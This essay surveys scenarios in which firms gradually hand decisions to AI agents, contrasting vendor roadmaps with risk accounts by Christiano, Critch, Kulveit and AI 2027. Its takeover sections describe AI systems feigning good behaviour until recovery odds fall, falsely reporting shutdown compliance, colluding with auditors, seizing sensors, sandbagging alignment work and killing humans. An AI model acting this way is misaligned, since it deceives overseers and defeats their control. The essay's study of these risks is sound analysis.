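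*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that several economic models predict a steep fall in labour's share of income once machines can do every economically valuable task better than people. That is a demanding condition. The paper adds that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work.

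Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect institutions to adopt AI anyway. The first is the competitive pressure that Critch also describes. The second is scale. A wholesaler that opens a new branch can copy its ordering agent in an afternoon but needs months to train a buyer. The third is a gap in regulation, since employers owe a clerk a minimum wage, safe conditions and social contributions but owe software none of these. The fourth is that people may stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace those skills. If students avoid accounting because they think agents will do it, there will be fewer good accountants, and the agents will look better by comparison. Governments could narrow the regulatory gap with a tax, but reversing the loss of skills would take much longer.

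*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to government. Institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck have good reason to remove it. The wholesaler's invoices are a similar case, since most of the remaining cost comes from the few that still go to a clerk. People keep their votes, but power moves to automated processes that work the same whether or not anyone takes part.

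Kulveit and colleagues think the parts of society are more likely to fail together than to correct one another, because economic power shapes both culture and political decisions. If companies stop paying wages, voters can elect a government that taxes the companies. But a government that depends on AI companies for its revenue will be reluctant to offend them, and if AI also produces most of what people read and watch, it affects what voters ask for. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile of the problem, gives the example of media companies whose AI makes ever more addictive entertainment and that end up with the means to sway elections.

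Pensioners are a difficult case for the third claim. In many democracies they do little paid work, yet governments treat them with great care because they vote. Explicit alignment can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states whose soldiers, officials and taxpayers are still people, often their own children, and that no society has yet tested whether votes would protect people without that support. This seems right, but it means that the central claim rests on a situation with no close historical precedent.

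David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gives two partial precedents for this loss of influence in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. English kings once had absolute power but later became figureheads. Both precedents show that people can lose influence while keeping their titles and much of their property. But in both cases the influence passed to other people, and those who lost it stayed comfortable.

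They are examples of relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people also lose the means to meet their basic needs, even though the economy may be growing. Some invented figures show how one could turn into the other. Take an economy that produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60, and suppose that AI cuts labour's share to 10 percent:

wages = labour's share × total output.

If output rises tenfold, workers receive 100 units. They are richer than before but have a much smaller share of the economy. If output only triples, they receive 30 and are poorer than before. They break even if output rises sixfold. Income from stocks or public benefits would help people, and they would be hurt if competition from automated companies raised the price of land or energy. Slower growth or higher rents could move a country from the first case to the second without any change in who controls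 what. By then, its citizens might have little influence left with which to demand a larger share.

### Whether the AI systems have to be misaligned

Christiano's version depends on AI systems lacking intent alignment. He introduces it as one of the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". The condition matters because an agent trying to do what the wholesaler's owner wanted would tell her that the complaints figure had become meaningless. Clarke suspects in a footnote that the same outcome could follow even if intent alignment were solved, but doesn't develop the point.

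In Critch's production web scenario, companies end up with objectives that nobody chose, so something in them is misaligned. But Critch doesn't think that making particular systems or companies safe would be enough if competition stayed as strong.

Kulveit and colleagues make the boldest claim, that people could lose influence even if each AI system faithfully pursued the goals it was given. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests this might happen because AI causes more new kinds of events than existing institutions can respond to, so that people lose control of those institutions whether or not anyone has lost control of the AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also considers gradual disempowerment a major problem, even in worlds that would have survived the other dangers of AI.

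80,000 Hours describes a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price collapse, because the AI had a far better strategy. The AI systems in this example don't disobey the directors, who can still change course but now know how much the company could lose. Boards of ordinary companies are often in the same position with a good chief executive. This becomes disempowerment when the loss would be so large that no board would ever accept it, or when directors can no longer judge whether the advice is good.

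The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes that faithful AI systems could disempower everyone. It finds that the most convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misalignment or end with power in the hands of a few people. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If agents faithfully serve their principals, the principals get what they want and everyone else loses. That would be grave, but it is an old kind of problem, and humanity as a whole would not have lost control. If even the principals don't get what they want, it is unclear in what sense the agents are aligned.

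The best reply is that an agent can be loyal and still unable to help. The wholesaler's owner may want the whole industry to automate more slowly, but her agent can't arrange that. It can only help her firm survive in the industry as it is, which means automating quickly. Her competitors' equally loyal agents do the same, and together they bring about an outcome that none of the owners chose.

This reply works only if better AI doesn't also make it easier for people to reach agreements. One reason 80,000 Hours lists for not worrying much is the hope that advanced AI would help people through these problems. That hope is reasonable for firms in one industry but weaker for rival states, which have more trouble checking what each other are doing. The essay does accept one version as distinct, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and this is close to Christiano's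 story of proxies.

### Attempts to define and model the loss

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test, partly because there is no agreed way to recognise it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of influence may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. It adds that the idea still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

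*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to a usable criterion. Survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. Meaningful influence doesn't require supervising every action or understanding every component. By this standard, a manager who oversees an AI system but never looks at individual invoices has lost nothing important as long as she could rebuild the accounts department. The second condition is harder to check, because a firm may not know whether it can take work back until it tries.

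Formal models make the assumptions easier to see. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as

wages paid to people ÷ all labour income, including what AI earns.

If human economic power is measured only by wages, it falls as AI does a larger share of the work and, by definition, reaches zero once AI does all of it. This measure leaves out ownership, so someone who earns no wages but owns half the robots counts as having no economic power, although she may be the most powerful person in the country.

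*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people and AI systems as two populations that affect each other. In the model, aligned AI activity benefits people, self-directed activity harms them, and AI's influence grows with its numbers. People keep AI aligned by choosing which systems to maintain, but this can break down in two ways. AI systems may become able to sustain their own growth, so the ones people chose become a shrinking share of the total. Or people may stop choosing carefully, because checking an AI system takes effort and those who never check share the benefits. The wholesaler has the same problem if it pays to vet its agents while its competitors benefit from the safer market without paying. If AI can also expand without human help, either breakdown can end in human extinction. The model doesn't show that real AI systems will behave this way, but the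 second route is useful because it shows how alignment could break down without the AI scheming or any one person acting foolishly.

At the other end of the scale, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the loss for one person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can now expect to achieve.

Both terms are measured against her original goals. Suppose a buyer could have saved her firm $100,000 a year by her own judgment. If she has come to rely on an AI adviser and can now expect to save only $80,000, her disempowerment is $20,000. With a good adviser, the figure may be negative, meaning she has gained. In this model, her goals stay the same while her power to achieve them without the adviser declines. The paper leaves for later the case in which the adviser changes her goals, which is closer to the manipulation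 Christiano worries about.

Losses of this kind could add up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, points out that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself but becomes disempowering when it leads people to misunderstand reality or make value judgments that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AI work faster and better than people without AI, they will win business from them even if their work departs from what people alone would have valued. As long as the buyer at each firm kept approving what her AI adviser suggested, more and more of the economy would run on judgments that people had made only in name.

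*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. A severe recession or a war could interrupt it before people had lost much influence. The criticism applies less to Christiano, who expects some states to slow their own AI progress and thinks they would quickly fall behind the others. A joint slowdown by the largest economies would be a bigger problem for his account.

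## The case that handover opens the way to takeover

People could lose influence gradually even if no AI system were trying to take it from them. In takeover scenarios, AI systems also have aims of their own and eventually resist correction. In the best-known version, a single AI becomes far more capable than people in a short time and seizes control before companies have made much use of it. Other scenarios begin with companies using AI for ordinary work. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, for example, starts from Tom Davidson's forecast that people will hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly human abilities. Any attempt at takeover would then come from systems that companies were already using.

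### Gaining influence by being useful

Christiano bases the second half of *What failure looks like* on how developers train AI. They try out huge numbers of policies, or ways of responding to situations, and keep those that score well. Some policies might understand the world and seek to expand their own influence. These would score well too, because developers deploy systems that perform well and discard the rest. At the plumbing wholesaler, a purchasing agent that wants to save the firm money would have the same record as one that saves money only to get a bigger budget.

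Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. It might do so often because influence helps with a great many goals, while the goal developers intend is very specific. But developers improve systems in small steps, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it. He made these judgments in 2019 about systems that nobody had yet built, and researchers have only begun to test them on real systems.

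Influence-seekers are hard to detect because a firm that gives more responsibility to agents that seem trustworthy also rewards agents for seeming trustworthy. Microsoft's trial period, in which an agent works alongside the clerks before it gets more autonomy, would expose an incompetent agent but not one that behaves well only until the trial ends. Christiano argues that attempts to suppress influence-seeking work only while the checker can outthink the system it checks. Once agents outthink people, the checker must also be an AI, and its training could have produced an influence-seeker too. McKinsey's critic and guardrail agents would carry this risk. They might still help if their developers had trained them very differently from the working agents, so that the two groups shared no aim.

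Some systems would fail early and visibly. An automated company might steal its customers' money, or a police system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger but disagree about its size, and he expects prevention to remain expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would have persuaded them to act.

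The danger is greatest once people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, people can switch off a system that misbehaves, so even an influence-seeker does best by cooperating. Some invented figures show how abruptly this could change. Suppose that continued good work brings a system 10 units of influence, a successful takeover would bring 100, and a failed one would bring nothing. If r is the chance that people regain control, an attempt pays when

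(1 − r) × 100 > 10,

which means when r is below 90 percent. A system that reasons this way behaves perfectly while r is 99 percent and turns on its owners when r reaches 89. Years of good behaviour under the first condition would tell the owners little about the second.

Christiano thinks the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, creating conditions that other systems weren't trained for and causing them to fail too. Frightened people would make things worse. It might look like the collapse of any other complicated system, except that the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and would be too sophisticated to remove. People could prepare by relying less on machines, but that would be expensive.

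In another version there is no visible catastrophe. Armies, police forces and government offices become so automated that their leaders' control depends on complicated machinery. One day a general finds that an order has been ignored. The leaders panic and order a strong response, but that order has to go through the same machinery. Something similar could happen in a company if its board voted to shut down the purchasing agents and sent the instruction to IT agents, which falsely reported that they had complied. The directors would keep all their legal powers but lose practical control of the agents.

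The word "influence" can make this sound gentler than it is. A commenter on the post complains that people come away thinking the scenarios involve no robot armies. The commenter argues that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems that gained control of it could take what they wanted by force.

### Factories that keep the reports good

Influence-seekers have aims that nobody gave them, but *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a takeover by systems that aim only for what their training rewarded, which is making things look good to the people judging them.

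In this scenario, AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, and decide what to invest in and which drones the army should buy. At first people can follow the systems' reasons. Later nobody can tell why one robot design is better than another, so people judge by results. Amazon's shareholders get their returns, customers like the products, and investment account balances go up.

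Christiano's story includes some early deceptions. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy also corrupts the communications, so that everything looks fine from outside. People fix these problems by penalising a system whenever a fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing a hundred cameras where there used to be one. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious a year later. This supervision is more thorough than what either Microsoft or McKinsey proposes, and it works for a long time.

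In this scenario, improving the sensors stops working because people can do it only by thinking of new ways they might be fooled, and they think no faster than before. Meanwhile, AI builds most of the sensors and the networks connecting them. Chief executives mainly decide what to delegate, and can discuss their own companies only because AI gives them talking points. People can train an AI auditor that never finds a problem, or a more sceptical one that always finds a problem it can't explain, but neither helps. To learn whether a factory makes household goods or weapons, they have to ask another AI system. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and most people's lives are getting better.

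The systems avoid any disaster that would show up in a report. Eventually they can get good reports more reliably by controlling the sensors than by keeping the world in order. They hack the cameras, seize the datacentres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano doesn't present this story as his forecast. He made alignment harder than he expects, society more competent and the outcome worse, and guesses that the story falls somewhere between the 10th and 20th percentile on each. He suspects that in reality AI systems would be committing widespread fraud much earlier, which would be bad for the victims but might stop companies from handing over so much. The story also leaves out the large amount of alignment research that AI assistants would be doing in the meantime. It takes about three years from the first strange changes to the end, and he finds a slower version much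 less frightening.

A firm that installs an AI system today usually has at least one person who understands both the system and the work it does. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects companies to automate the setup of AI systems too. At the wholesaler, a manager has to know how ordering works to set up an ordering agent, but perhaps nobody would need to know if another agent set it up.

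### A company that hands over its own research

If AI improves very quickly, the same problems could arise inside one AI company before they spread through the economy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to build better ones.

OpenBrain passes through all four stages in under two years. In early 2026 its assistant, Agent-1, speeds up progress on algorithms by 50 percent. A year later each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies. By June 2027, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 form a kind of corporation inside the company, with its own subdivisions and managers. Most staff can no longer contribute, and even the best researchers often suggest ideas that the AI tested weeks earlier. Agent-3 also advises on budgets and on relations with the government. Its short-term advice proves good, so the leaders become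 less sceptical, and the company moves from stage 3 toward stage 4 without anyone deciding that it should.

In *AI 2027*, by September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking about 50 times as fast as people, and OpenBrain's staff "can barely follow along anymore". The scenario compares the staff to a board of directors. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks, and for honesty only where someone could check. It has come to value AI research and its own growing influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain already trusts it with important work, including the company's cybersecurity.

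Researchers find signs of this plan. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity show that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

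In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Three older systems monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third is Agent-4 itself. Agent-5 gains power mostly through good advice and ordinary lobbying. The economy is booming and optimism is high in December 2027, but this is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 is later "nominally monitored", and the authorities accept almost everything it recommends. American and Chinese AI systems then make a secret deal, while human leaders and managers pretend to do their jobs. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

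In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that the Agent-4 copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its aims are still wrong, but it has to reason in readable English, so it can't plot without someone noticing. The researchers read its reasoning and work out how to train an aligned successor. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. People survive and poverty ends, but the AI answers to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

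The committee's vote matters because people can still shut Agent-4 down. The slowdown also depends on luck afterwards. OpenBrain loses its lead, and by December 2027 DeepCent's systems are about as capable as its own. OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again because it has far more computing power, but its new training method also has to work. Even in this ending, people lose track of the research. By April 2028 the staff can't keep up with the new superintelligent system, and AI has written most of the case for trusting it. The staff are safe because the system has the right aims, which they couldn't have confirmed for themselves.

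The race ending of *AI 2027* came first and followed what seemed most plausible. A note to the scenario explains that the slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. *AI 2027* does not recommend that ending as a plan, but the same team has since published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox write that in this plan the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have companies in several countries advance slowly and openly, sharing everything except the trained models.

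The scenario's date is only a rough guide. When the scenario was published, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025, they moved their forecast for fully automated coding about 18 months later, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents were improving faster than it had expected. The size of OpenBrain's lead matters more to the plot than the year. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only one month behind, which would make a pause even harder to justify.

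### Sorting the scenarios

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios by speed, the number of AI systems involved and the kind of misalignment. It defines takeover as any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition includes Christiano's scenario, in which humans slowly lose influence to the pursuit of measurable targets.

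They distinguish two kinds of misalignment. In outer misalignment, the system pursues its training target, but the target is wrong. If the wholesaler rewards an agent when fewer late deliveries are recorded, the agent might learn to record late deliveries as on time. In inner misalignment, the system picks up a different goal during training. The same agent might come to value staying in use, and deliver on time only for that reason. The table applies these criteria to the main scenarios, including *AI 2027*, which came out four years after the classification.

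| Scenario | Speed | AI systems | Misalignment | When people can no longer correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | Once it has rapidly improved itself |
| Measurable targets (Christiano, 2019) | Gradual | Many | Outer, fairly close to what people want | No clear moment |
| Good reports (Christiano, 2021) | Gradual, then accelerating | Many | Outer, aimed at looking good | When the systems can fool or seize the sensors |
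| Production web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer, aimed at production | When companies can withstand a shutdown |
| Influence-seekers (Christiano, 2019) | Gradual, with a sudden break | Many | Inner | During a crisis that people can't recover from |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Months | One leader, then two that collude | Mostly inner | Around the end of 2027 |

Clarke and Martin argue that the further a system's goal is from what people want, the sooner people lose control. A system that seeks human approval has to keep everything looking good, which takes great skill. A system that seeks influence only has to keep people from taking back control. The number of systems may matter less than it seems, because many can end up acting as one. A reader of *What failure looks like* suggests that AI-run companies could merge more easily than human ones, until a single AI controlled a country's whole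 economy.

Researchers haven't settled on one scenario. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which specialists in AI safety and governance estimated how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about if one occurred. On average, they gave 16 percent to sudden superintelligence, 18 percent to measurable targets and 16 percent to influence-seekers, with the rest going to war, misuse and other causes. These estimates don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. But the specialists evidently took the scenarios that begin with ordinary deployment at least as seriously as the sudden one.

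### How the slow path can lead to the sudden one

A firm at stage 3 has given its agents much of what a takeover would require. They can make payments, hold passwords and deal with suppliers, so an agent with aims of its own wouldn't need to break in. The firm may also have dismissed the people who could do the work without them. In the invented example above, each such staff cut lowers r, the chance that people regain control. The firm could therefore make a takeover attempt worthwhile for its agents even if the agents themselves stay the same.

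Gradual problems also make the more dangerous ones harder to recognise. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy. A manager who catches an agent inflating its figures can't tell whether it has a badly chosen target or is trying to win a larger role. Either way, she will probably correct the target and move on. If influence-seeking systems have become entrenched by then, Christiano expects a "rapid phase transition" from a world of badly chosen targets to one where people have lost control completely.

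A gradual handover can also make takeover less likely, because it gives people time to study failures while they can still switch systems off. If one firm discovers a fraud, others may learn from it. The sudden break also requires systems with long-term aims that extend beyond their tasks. Clarke and Martin suggest that without such aims, failures might be disorganised breakdowns rather than attempts to seize control. Those breakdowns could still ruin companies, but no system would be trying to stop people from making repairs.

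In his interview with AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation, an average that includes the cases where alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to 100 percent if people failed completely. He therefore seems to have considered complete failure fairly unlikely, but likely enough to be one of the largest threats to humanity's future.

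## What the accounts share, and the sceptics who reject it

Vendors and risk writers write for different readers, but they describe nearly the same changes inside a firm, in the same order. The table places both accounts on the four-stage scale.

| Stage | Who decides | What people do | What the firm measures | What an outsider would see | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Employees and managers | Their usual work, with AI drafts and suggestions | Hours saved, staff using the assistant | The same firm, answering email faster | Microsoft's phase 1; Critch's management assistant while it only recommends |
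| 2. Delegated tasks | People choose tasks and approve results, agents choose the steps | Write instructions, check results | Tasks completed, error rates | More output from the same staff | Microsoft's phase 2; the teams of Agent-2 copies in *AI 2027* |
| 3. Whole processes | Agents, within limits that managers set | Set limits, watch dashboards, handle exceptions | Cost per case, number of exceptions, profit | Quick service, low prices, fewer layers of management | Microsoft's phase 3; McKinsey's agentic organization; Critch's firms before their managers leave; Christiano's factories while people can still follow their reasons |
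| 4. The whole firm | Agents, strategy included | Approve recommendations and sign reports | Output and returns, as agents report them | A thriving company whose directors cannot explain its choices | OpenAI's level 5, if no board directs it; Critch's production web; Christiano's later factories; Agent-4 and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* |

Up to stage 3, a company plan and a risk scenario fit easily in the same row. In both, agents take over routine decisions because they are quicker and cheaper, managers supervise the work they used to do themselves, and customers are pleased. A scale with only four steps makes the accounts look more alike than they are, because it leaves out speed. The full change takes decades in Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025) and under two years in *AI 2027*.

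Microsoft's plan stops at stage 3. In a playbook, Microsoft calls a company at this stage an "emerging end-state", but also describes agents as handling "an increasing share of tasks and decisions". If that share keeps growing, stage 3 may not be the final stage.

Most of the harm in the risk scenarios comes after directors stop understanding their own companies. Kulveit and colleagues are the main exception, because the mechanism they describe starts at stage 3, when the clerks leave and companies stop paying their wages.

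The accounts therefore disagree about how AI will change firms' need for people. Microsoft predicts that as agents do more of the step-by-step work, firms will need people more to set direction, define standards and judge results. The AI users it surveyed in 2026 seem to agree. Asked which human skills matter most as AI takes on more work, 50 percent named quality control of AI output and 46 percent named critical thinking. Kulveit and colleagues predict the opposite, because they expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Both could be right at different times. Firms may need more human direction until agents become good at directing work, and less after that, so surveys of firms at stage 2 can't show what will happen at stage 4.

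McKinsey's Alexis Krivkovich also says, on the firm's podcast, that companies need "two-way doors, not one-way doors", so that they can pull back from an experiment that fails. Critch and Christiano would presumably welcome the advice but doubt that a firm at stage 3 could follow it for long. Krivkovich expects agents to take over much of the quality control and review that managers, and even senior leaders, used to do. A firm that had handed over this work would find it harder to know when to pull back.

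### The mortgage bank again

McKinsey describes a future bank where AI agents, supervised by humans, take a customer from house-hunting to a paid-out loan. With very few changes, this description would become a risk scenario.

Christiano would probably start with the agents' targets. The agent that suggests houses presumably scores well when customers buy, and the underwriting agent scores well when they accept profitable loans and keep up the payments. An agent that knows a customer's finances well enough to tailor an offer also knows roughly the most she would pay. The compliance agents check the deal against the bank's policies, so they would pass a legal, profitable loan even if it was a mistake for her. The later offers of furnishing and renovation that McKinsey describes would reach someone who has just taken on a large debt.

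Critch would look at competition from other banks. Krivkovich imagines a customer whose AI agent moves her money between accounts to get the best rate, which would remove the inertia that banks have long relied on. The agent might protect her from a bad mortgage. But if a bank paused for a day so that a loan officer could think, the agent would already have taken her business elsewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues would point out that fewer people in the redesigned bank can resist a harmful loan. At present, a loan officer who thinks a loan will ruin a family can advise against it, delay it or complain to the regulator. A writer on takeover would notice that agents can approve a loan and send the money, which would help an AI system pursue aims of its own.

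This is consistent with McKinsey's version, because in both the customer gets her house and the supervisors see a completed case. Differences between the two readings would show up years later, in default rates and in what she paid compared with what other banks charged, or sooner if a worried supervisor tried to find out why the agents had chosen that loan. The bank doesn't exist yet, so the sinister reading has no more evidence behind it than the cheerful one. But a real bank could publish its prices and defaults, and a regulator could ask the supervisor to explain a loan.

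### When one side's success is the other's loss

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say in the economy, is the clearest case of a disagreement about values. Kulveit and colleagues think rapid growth could hide the change. At the extreme, nearly all economic activity would support AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that no person understands and that serve no human purpose. For Kulveit and colleagues, the loss is that people could no longer direct resources toward goals they chose, however well they lived.

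The same world could be a great success by a roadmap's measures. Revenue and margins would be up at every firm, and the remaining staff might well say they were thriving.

Anyone who calls this outcome a success must believe that what people receive matters much more than who decides. Most of us accept this in parts of our lives; few airline passengers, for example, want a vote on the route. But they must also believe that the prosperity would last after people had lost the means to defend it, which is a doubtful prediction. Even someone who cares only about living standards has a reason to keep some influence, as insurance.

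Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that collective control be worth having for its own sake, even if the prosperity is secure, and that people have a meaningful say today. A clerk at the wholesaler has a wage and a vote but has never directed the economy, and she might reasonably ask what she would be losing. Their best answer is that her influence is mostly shared, because millions of purchases, votes and refusals together shape what firms and governments do. That seems right, though many people might accept such a thinly spread loss in exchange for a good income.

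A hypothetical offer helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Someone promises the wholesaler's owner twice her current income for life if AI agents make every decision about the firm and she can never overrule them. If she refuses because she doubts the promise, she is making a prediction. If she believes the promise and still refuses, she values control itself. Many owners have sold firms on roughly these terms and been content, but they could still start another firm or spend the money in an economy that responded to people. If everyone accepted the offer, neither option would remain.

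Whether people think humans should keep control does not depend much on how they feel about AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, expresses concern that fear of AI will lead to bad restrictions on it. It also argues that people should control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and that no amount of technological progress would justify giving up practical control of AI companies or other human institutions. Microsoft, too, promises a company that people lead. Hardly anyone in these debates openly defends prosperity without control, so most of the dispute is about whether people would lose control.

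### The case that handover will be slow

Both sides usually assume that once agents can do a firm's work, the firm will soon let them. The best-known critics of this assumption are the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They count technologies that transform society as "normal", but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

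They argue that a new AI capability takes effect only after many steps, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank group these steps into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. In the wholesaler's case, a laboratory would first train a model that can read invoices. A software company then has to build a product that works with the wholesaler's accounts, and the clerks have to learn which invoices it gets wrong. Finally, the wholesaler has to change who may approve a payment, and satisfy its auditor, its insurer and perhaps the law. A better model shortens the first step but may do little to speed up the rest.

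Narayanan compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came after they rearranged the whole factory. McKinsey says much the same about firms that add AI to old processes. It concludes that they should redesign quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the redesign to take decades because similar changes have taken that long before.

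They added to the argument in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The guide's slogan is that deployment is not diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors in one survey used AI for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

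These examples are now old, and the one about ChatGPT also suggests that some barriers disappear as soon as someone improves the product. According to the guide, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI's software began choosing the model automatically. The guide's better example of a lasting barrier is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

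The guide also cites the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and in 2021 published a forecast of the next five years. His predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but he later conceded that those about its social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's theory.

Unreliable agents are another reason for firms to wait. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each handle 95 percent of the wholesaler's invoices correctly, but one always fails on invoices in foreign currencies and the other fails at random. The firm can use the first agent right away by sending foreign-currency invoices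 to a clerk, but to use the second safely it would have to check every invoice.

### Cancelled projects and new concessions

In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most projects were early experiments driven by hype. Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and assistants as agents. According to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), Gartner thought only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents were genuine.

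This forecast supports the sceptics less than its headline suggests. Nobody can check it before the end of 2027, and even if it comes true, more than half of the projects may survive. Firms that try many things and drop the failures can still change quickly. Gartner itself expected the surviving projects to matter. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* reports a companion forecast that agents will make at least 15 percent of daily work decisions on their own by 2028. The relabelling is a bigger problem for the surveys, because a manager who has bought a renamed chatbot may sincerely report that her firm uses agents.

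The sceptics have since conceded a good deal about what agents can do. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had added measures against cheating after an earlier run, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Their argument depends on firms being slow to adopt agents, even capable ones.

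Readers have objected that AI could bring about the same change even if it does so slowly. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as allowing that AI could take over most of the decisions of Apple's chief executive. People moved into mental work when machines replaced physical labour, and the post raises the question of where they would move once machines do mental work too. If this reading is fair, the future the sceptics expect could lead to the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a few decades later. The delay would still matter a great deal, because institutions would have more time to find out what goes wrong.

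Narayanan has another answer, which is that nobody has to pursue total automation. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that AI can develop in other directions. They think too much research now goes into replacing workers and too little into tools that make teams of people more capable, and they blame this partly on economic incentives and the culture of computer science. But Critch's argument is about these same incentives, so the answer works only if someone changes them.

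### What firms report

The fullest recent figures come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, for which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at companies of all sizes in May and June.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms scaling agents (revenue of at least $1 billion) | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller firms scaling agents | 22% | 22% |
| Respondents who attribute any operating profit to AI | 39% | 37% |
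| Respondents who expect AI to cut their firm's workforce in the next year | 32% | 39% |
| Respondents who say AI contributed to a cut in the past year | – | 14% |

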